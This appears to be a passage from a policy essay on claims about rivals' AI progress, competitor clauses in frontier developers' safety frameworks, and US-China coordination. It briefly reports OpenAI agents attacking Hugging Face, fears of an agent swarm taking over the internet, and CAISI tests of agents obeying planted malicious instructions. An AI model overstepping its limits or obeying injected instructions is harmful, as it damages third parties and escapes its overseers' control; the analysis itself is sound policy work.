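That same month, Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully. They still acted as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. She thinks principal-agent problems made the dilemma worse. These arise when the people who carry out an order have different interests or information from the person who gave it. An official who had spent four years hiding documents on Saddam's orders might well have been afraid to hand them over, even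 when ordered to.

PBS (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Saddam wanted the world to think Iraq was better armed than it was. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat in its war with Iran in the 1980s. According to the Arms Control Association, he also believed that his chemical and biological weapons had stopped the United States from overthrowing him after the 1991 war. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iran was still the main reason he wanted such weapons.

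Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* explains that Saddam wanted to look armed because weakness might invite an attack, especially from Iran, but eventually realised that he had to convince Western governments he was disarmed. Iraq told the United Nations that it had destroyed the weapons. However, its government's actions created ambiguity, including deceptions that left even Saddam's own generals unsure, according to *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*, an opinion column in The Christian Science Monitor.

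Duelfer's and Braut-Hegghammer's explanations can both be true, and inspectors would have had trouble telling a deliberate bluff from the behaviour of frightened subordinates. Much of the evidence about Saddam's motives comes from former officials whom the Americans had detained. They had reason to blame him, and few had been free to ask him what he intended.

Iraq's denial was also true only of its weapons. Saddam's secretary said that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Many officials close to Saddam expected him to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, as did one of his science advisers, who never heard him say so explicitly. Western governments that distrusted his intentions were therefore probably right, but their distrust made it easier for them to be wrong about what weapons he had. A developer that truthfully said it had stopped a dangerous project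 could face similar doubts if it kept the staff and knowledge to restart it.

### Claims about China's lag in 2025 and 2026

People who say a rival is behind in AI usually say by how much, and listeners may find the same estimate reassuring or alarming. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, told a conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI, not years. The White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks was arguing that overly strict export rules would drive other countries to buy Chinese technology, and a small gap made that danger seem more immediate. But someone who wanted stricter rules could reply that a country with a lead of only three months shouldn't sell its rival good chips.

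On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times, "China is going to win the AI race." He contrasted China's cheap energy with Western regulation and cynicism. Within hours Nvidia published a statement from him that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America needed to win by racing ahead and attracting developers around the world. The second statement put America ahead, but Nvidia's aims had not changed. Opponents of chip controls could cite either statement as a warning that America was cutting itself off from a huge market. Supporters could point out that Huang wanted to sell chips to China, the country he had predicted would win.

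Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. He added that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. The first claim suggests that three years of chip controls had not kept China far behind, and the second that American companies still had an advantage worth protecting.

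That same month, several leaders of Chinese laboratories spoke at a conference in Beijing. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic in the next three to five years. He said that American laboratories had far more computing power for research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models. Zhipu had sold its first shares to the public only days earlier, so he had a reason to sound more confident.

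These admissions are among the more believable claims of being behind in AI, because the speakers were addressing a home audience and what they said went against their companies' commercial interests. The speakers might still have wanted more help from their government, and Lin was guessing about his competitors' plans. Supporters of chip controls could cite his complaint about computing power as evidence that the controls were working. Opponents could answer that a rival so far from overtaking anyone was a poor reason for more restrictions.

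Each side can fit almost any gap into its argument:

| | Supporters of chip controls | Opponents of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| **China is close behind** | The lead is fragile and needs protection | The controls have failed |
| **China is far behind** | The controls are working | The danger is exaggerated |

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, he said that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that access to chips would determine whether it stayed there. He added that if America were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months of that time making its own models safe. A reassuring claim that a rival is behind can therefore support caution as well as complacency, if the people who make it are willing to use up some of the lead.

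### What measurements of the gap cover

Researchers have tried to replace these impressions with measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

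Both estimates concern time. If a leading model reaches a certain level of performance in January and an open model reaches it in May, the lag is four months. Epoch's figure reflects general ability across many tests, so an open model that is good at mathematics can make up for being worse at something else. The institute's figure covers one field, where a model often has to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. Small differences in reliability then matter a lot. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about 67 per cent of the time, whereas one that manages 95 per cent will do so only about 36 per cent of the time. (This assumes it can't recover from a mistake.)

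Developers can also train a model for the kinds of questions in well-known public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work. That could help explain a longer lag on specialised tasks. But the two estimates overlap at four months, so they may not disagree.

Neither estimate directly measures the gap between Chinese and American AI. The estimates are a useful guide because many of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. The estimates also exclude models that laboratories are using privately. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the gap between public models.

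A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much two models differ in ability. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every eight months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long. If it doubles every four months, the same lag leaves the model able to handle tasks only half as long. Tang could therefore be right that the gap is widening even if the lag in months has not changed.

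The measurements support some public claims better than others. Sacks's three to six months and Hassabis's "matter of months" are close to both estimates, although the two men were talking about Chinese models rather than all open models. Huang's "nanoseconds" was a figure of speech that no test could confirm. The measurements cannot check Lin's forecast, because a follower can stay four months behind for years without overtaking the leader.

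### What makes a reassurance believable

Measurements can help test claims about capability, but a rival that says it is not racing is also making a claim about its intentions. In his work on reassurance, Andrew Kydd argues that a costly signal can make such a claim believable. A large sacrifice isn't enough on its own, though, because an expansionist state that plans to take advantage of a relaxed rival may be willing to give up even more than a security-seeking state would.

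The payoffs used earlier for the arms race show why. A security-seeker gets 4 from mutual restraint and 2 if both sides race, so it would give up as much as 2 to convince its rival. Suppose an expansionist gets 5 from racing against a rival that holds back and 2 if both race, so it would give up as much as 3. If sending the signal would lower either side's payoff by 2.5, only the expansionist will send it.

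A useful concession therefore has to take away what the expansionist would use to exploit the rival's trust. Suppose a certain weapon is mainly good for attack, so giving it up lowers a security-seeker's payoff by 1 but an expansionist's by 3.5. The security-seeker ends up with 3 and gains from the deal. The expansionist would end up with 1.5, so it prefers to keep the weapon and race.

Gorbachev made a concession of this kind in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Any invasion of Western Europe would have depended heavily on tanks. But he continued to hide the biological weapons programme, which shows that a government can be sincere about one weapon while lying about another.

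A government may hesitate to make a large concession first. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed starting with small ones. One side announces a limited step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for the rival to promise anything, and invites the rival to take a step of its own. The rival must be able to check each step, and the first side keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the rival responds well, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds to that move only and then tries again.

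The usual example is John F. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement probably helped, but the three countries had been negotiating a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had given them a strong reason to finish.

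Inspection can reassure a rival without requiring either side to give up much, as long as the inspectors would be likely to find a violation. The listener in the earlier example thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a hidden programme. If inspectors would find such a programme half the time and they find nothing, the listener's suspicion falls to 43 per cent. If they would find it 90 per cent of the time, it falls to 13 per cent. But if the listener believes the work has moved to places the inspectors will never visit, so that they would find it only 5 per cent of the time, suspicion falls only to 59 per cent, the same as after a bare denial. This is roughly how the theory about universities and private companies kept Petrovsky's visit from easing Soviet suspicions.

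In private, a government can show a rival secret evidence that it could not publish, and can make concessions that would embarrass it at home. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. But a private statement is no harder to fake than a public one, and Gorbachev's false denials about biological weapons were private. Private channels are therefore more useful for passing on evidence than for making promises.

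Amodei told Schneider that no law binds both the United States and China. He guessed that treaties and joint goals might still make AI about 10 per cent safer, which he thought worth having. He said a much larger improvement would require compelling evidence that AI threatened both countries. A laboratory that found such evidence could share it with its rivals, who could repeat the test without having to trust anyone's intentions.

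### What a developer or government could show

A frontier developer that wanted to prove it was not racing might delay a release. This would cost it revenue but be weak evidence of its longer-term plans, because it could keep training its next model in the meantime. Limiting the computing power it uses for training would be more convincing, because a company that meant to get ahead in secret would need that computing power most.

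Inspectors would have to check that limit. The biological weapons case suggests that inspecting one data centre would not be enough, since a company can rent computing elsewhere, as Chinese developers have done abroad. Inspectors would need records of all the chips a company owns or rents, and a way to confirm what it used them for. The company would probably want to hide its research methods, so inspectors might check the amount of computing without seeing the code. That would protect trade secrets but could miss a breakthrough that needed fewer chips.

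Iraq's mistake is easier to avoid. A developer that cancels a dangerous training run or deletes a model should keep a record and let outsiders watch, even if acting quietly would be quicker and less embarrassing. It should also disclose what it still has, such as the training data and the team that built the model, because people who find out later will doubt the rest of its account.

Governments could try Osgood's method with steps small enough to survive domestic criticism. The United States might announce that its military would not use AI for a specific purpose for six months, and invite China to choose a limit of its own. Both sides would need to be able to observe the purpose chosen, which rules out many military uses of software. Officials would also have to stop their own agencies from undermining the message, as the FBI and the army did after 1969.

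An official who says that China is behind can make the claim more believable by supporting longer safety testing at home, because someone who privately thought China was about to take the lead would be reluctant to do that. If an official calls the lead secure but says there is no time for tests, listeners have reason to doubt one of the two statements.

Chinese laboratories that say they are behind have the hardest claim to prove. Outsiders can test the models they release, as an American government centre has done with DeepSeek's. Such tests show that a laboratory is at least that capable, but they cannot rule out a better, unreleased model. Records of the laboratory's chips would help outsiders estimate how much better such a model could be.

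## Safety commitments and safety claims that depend on a rival

A developer's safety promise is easiest to believe if it holds whatever competitors do. But the safety policies of several frontier developers include competitor clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards in response to what a rival does. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore lead a developer to weaken a safeguard without any new law or budget.

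### What three developers may relax

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause. The framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If another developer releases a model with such an ability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

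Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, depends more on rivals. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now delay a model only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

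Google DeepMind's reservation is the broadest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| | Trigger | Who judges | What may be relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards for that ability |
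| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Anthropic has no significant lead | Anthropic's leaders | The promise to delay |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | Any safeguard in the framework |

Accusing a rival of carelessness could therefore give OpenAI or Google a reason to relax its safety commitments, while a claim about the gap with a rival could release Anthropic from its promise. An American competitor that skips safety tests would have the same effect as a Chinese one.

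### How two developers could both lower their standards

Suppose two developers rate their safeguards from 0 to 100, and both are at 80. Each reserves the right to lower its safeguards as long as it stays 5 points above the other. But each underestimates the other by 15 points, because outsiders hear about a model's failures more often than about the checks that prevented other failures. Each developer believes its rival is at 65, so it drops to 70. Each then believes its rival is at 55, so it drops to 60. Both lose 10 points every round while sincerely believing they are safer than their rival.

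The decline continues as long as the error is larger than the margin. If each underestimated the other by only 3 points, it would believe the rival was at 77, and staying 5 points above that would leave no room to relax. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore more important than its promise to stay ahead, because staying ahead of a rival it has misjudged protects nobody. Two developers cannot each be safer than the other, so if both invoke such a clause against each other at the same time, at least one must be wrong. A public announcement would give the rival a chance to point out the error.

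Anthropic's newer condition, a promise to delay when ahead, can fail to delay anyone even when developers judge their positions correctly. If two developers are level, the promise binds neither of them. If one is six months ahead, it binds only that one, and only while that developer believes it has that lead. A false report that the rival has nearly caught up would release it from the promise. The same mistaken belief makes a leader less careful in the race models, but here the company has told the public in advance how it would respond.

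### Whether one careful company should hold back alone

Developers defend these clauses by arguing that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose the money, staff and models it needs for safety research. Amodei (2026) gives a fuller version of this defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which relies on a "race to the top" in which competitors copy a careful company's safety practices. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

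Amodei concedes that this plan has a tension, because a leading company can influence others more but also accelerates the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the plan still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he believes even the best practices are inadequate. Dario Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.

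Promises to admit outside evaluators provide a small test of the theory that AI companies will copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise, and by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

The defence is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model refuses least. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI would prevent little harm by keeping its own safeguards strict. But if the rival's model is less capable, the criminal has a reason to prefer OpenAI's, so its safeguards still matter. American officials who say that Chinese models are both unsafe and well behind American ones therefore give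 American companies no reason to relax their safeguards.

Accident risks from different developers add up in a way that misuse risks may not. Suppose a careless developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system in a given year, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is just under 6 per cent. If the careful developer lowers its standards to match its rival's, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent, and the rival's carelessness does not reduce that added risk.

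Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to how developers decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped establish risk analysis for nuclear power. He recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. He worked during the nuclear arms race, but he based the limit on public values. In a competitor clause, by contrast, the acceptable risk depends on what a rival does, and the company decides when to change it.

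Developers could reply that a country can refuse to build an unsafe reactor, but nobody can keep the effects of an uncontrolled AI system inside one country, so a fixed limit for each company would not make the total risk acceptable. This is a good argument for rules that cover everyone, but a weaker one for letting each company loosen its own limit, because a fixed limit would at least stop a careful company from adding to the danger.

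### Claims that Chinese models are unsafe

Evidence that a rival is careless therefore helps a company with a competitor clause, and also one that only wants customers. In early 2025 Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic had tested whether models would give out information about biological weapons that people could not easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but he thought they might be within a year or two.

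Amodei's first statement was about DeepSeek's safeguards, and his second was about how dangerous its model was. A model that never refuses has poor safeguards, but it is only dangerous if it also knows enough to help someone cause harm. Amodei kept these points separate in the interview, but anyone who repeats only the first statement makes DeepSeek sound much more dangerous than he did. He also advised DeepSeek's engineers to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Anthropic would have little reason to offer this help if it only wanted to discredit a competitor.

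The US government has published more detailed tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 94 per cent compliance with malicious requests that Anthropic cites comes from this evaluation. CAISI also tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.

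These results matter because a company that gives such an agent access to its email could lose passwords or money. But some of the difference may come from how developers release their models. DeepSeek lets people download its models and run them without the filters it adds to its own service, whereas users of a closed American model always get the developer's filters. In a paper in Nature that month, DeepSeek reported that R1 without filters had a moderate level of safety, comparable to an earlier OpenAI model, and did better with them. The result without filters is useful to someone choosing a model to download, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of DeepSeek's app.

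CAISI's report covered much more than safety. It found that GPT-5-mini cost about a third less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that American AI was dominating and why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Critics who think such tests serve competition have a point, because a price comparison doesn't help anyone judge a safety risk. But Lutnick's motives don't make the measurements wrong, and researchers can repeat many of the tests on models that anyone can download.

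In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones. Testers could make such evaluations more convincing abroad by applying the same safety tests to American open models, publishing the failures just as prominently, and leaving the sales comparison to another office. The criticised Chinese laboratories would also benefit if they could see from the evaluations how to improve their results.

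Chinese developers have made safety promises of their own. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept.

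These documents make it hard to argue that Chinese developers ignore catastrophic risk. They do not show that the developers keep their promises. DeepSeek's poor results in September 2025 came after it signed. The same doubt applies to American policies. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a different one as its real policy. Outsiders would learn more from testing both countries' models than from comparing documents.

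### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research is the use of AI to develop better AI. A saved copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 867 of them named. The total later passed 1,300.

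The signatories had reasons to stay silent. Slower progress could reduce the value of their shares, and signing publicly could annoy their employers, which may be why nearly a quarter remained anonymous. Their support is therefore better evidence of real concern than a similar statement from people with nothing to lose, though it does not prove that they were right about the technology. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and concluded that the claim of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research had empirical support.

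Amodei's September essay used the employees' phrase and linked to their statement. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had carried out their attacks. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

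By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two spent this way could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. After installing evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which would require government support. The last step was coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of it, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

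Amodei also asked American policymakers to restrict China by withholding advanced chips, stopping chip smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, and he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### The American replies

The heads of several competing laboratories supported the essay within two days. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind the campaign, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

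Trump cited China in his argument against the proposal. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he saw as a conspiracy against AI and data centres. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

Trump and Amodei agreed that China must not take the lead, so Amodei's warning gave Trump no reason to slow down. Amodei had accepted Trump's argument himself in the 2025 interview. He raised the objection to safety laws that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed down, and called it "absolutely correct". His solution then, as in 2026, was to use chip controls to build a large enough lead that America could give up some of it for safety. But once a speaker has persuaded people that a rival is dangerous, those people can use the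 danger to support a policy the speaker opposes. Trump agreed that China was a threat but rejected the slowdown, and he was also less strict than Amodei on chip sales.

Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example is a problem for defenders of competitor clauses, since Meta held back without waiting for anyone. But delaying one release is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down for a year or two, and no outsider had to agree that Meta's delay was long enough.

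Other critics accepted the danger but did not want the companies to manage it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition for customers and investors was pushing the industry towards the worst outcomes, so he did not trust the industry to regulate itself. In the November essay, Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. This answers part of Karpf's objection, but a company that helps write the rules can still write them to suit itself.

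### Slowing down while staying ahead

American companies can slow down and still keep a large lead if something also slows China. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and work at three quarters of their normal speed for a year. They make nine months of progress while Chinese laboratories, at full speed, make 12, so the lead shrinks to three months. To keep it at six, chip controls and other restrictions would have to slow the Chinese laboratories by a quarter as well. This is why, as Kumari notes, Amodei acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

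The restrictions also carry risks that this arithmetic leaves out. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as a choice between making deals with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, but considers something in between more likely. A plan that relies on several years of strict controls could fail for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

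Bauschard questions whether the lead is worth so much. He calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. Amodei could answer that a government cannot wait for proof of domination before preparing for it. But the less likely the winner is to keep control of its AI, the less a country gains from winning and the more it should be willing to give up for an agreement.

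### Can a "grave danger" also be a partner?

Governments do not need arms control with countries they trust. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) while considering it the main threat to American security. Throughout the talks, the United States and its allies also restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Amodei cites SALT as a precedent, and it supports him on this point. An American leader who had never criticised China might also find it harder to persuade Congress that an agreement was safe.

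About two weeks after the essay, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their agreement also suggests that hostile descriptions of a rival need not prevent talks. In November Amodei welcomed the planned channel. He still wanted Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei's offer also lacks the parity behind SALT. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had forces of roughly comparable strength, and the first agreement even left the Soviets with more ICBM launchers. Moscow did not have to accept permanent inferiority to get a deal. Amodei asks China to slow down while its rival tries to keep the largest possible lead, and his insistence on the controls rules out the concession Beijing would probably want most. China would gain some protection from American accidents, but American companies would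 already provide part of that by slowing down on their own.

Falcucci thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He accepts that the chip controls may be sound, but would emphasize them less and emphasize more what both countries stand to lose. That could make it easier for a Chinese official to support talks, though the official would still notice the controls. In the race models, softer language might reduce enmity a little, but the controls would still be a reason for it.

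The New Indian Express applies a more formal model, from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Two competitors choose to pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up.

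The newspaper thinks Amodei expects the second of these outcomes and wants to prevent it by limiting China's chips. In the model, however, the follower stops racing when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. In the model, a larger prize for winning also leaves fewer situations in which both sides would choose to pause, so Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may make agreement harder. If the model is right, evidence that AI is dangerous to everyone would help Amodei's plan more than further warnings about what China would do with a lead. The OpenAI attack was evidence of that kind, and people could accept it whatever they thought of the Communist Party.

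Amodei made a better offer in the 2025 interview, saying that the plan could not just be to "crush our adversaries" and that America should use its lead to negotiate an arrangement that benefited everyone. For example, American companies could rent powerful models to China for developing drugs or producing energy, while blocking military uses. China would then gain something besides safety. But Beijing has seen Washington loosen and tighten chip sales within months, so it would want a guarantee that access would last.

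Even two willing governments would need a way to check each other. Satellites could count missile launchers, but from outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express points out. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one possible measure, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. It published figures on how its models' perplexity (roughly, how badly they predict the next piece of text) had improved over time, and called on others to do the same. Such figures could help laboratories that already trust each other, but a laboratory that wanted to cheat could leave out its best model.

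The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification methods. Engineers could begin that work while their governments still called each other dangerous, and neither side would have to give up its chips or its lead to test the methods.
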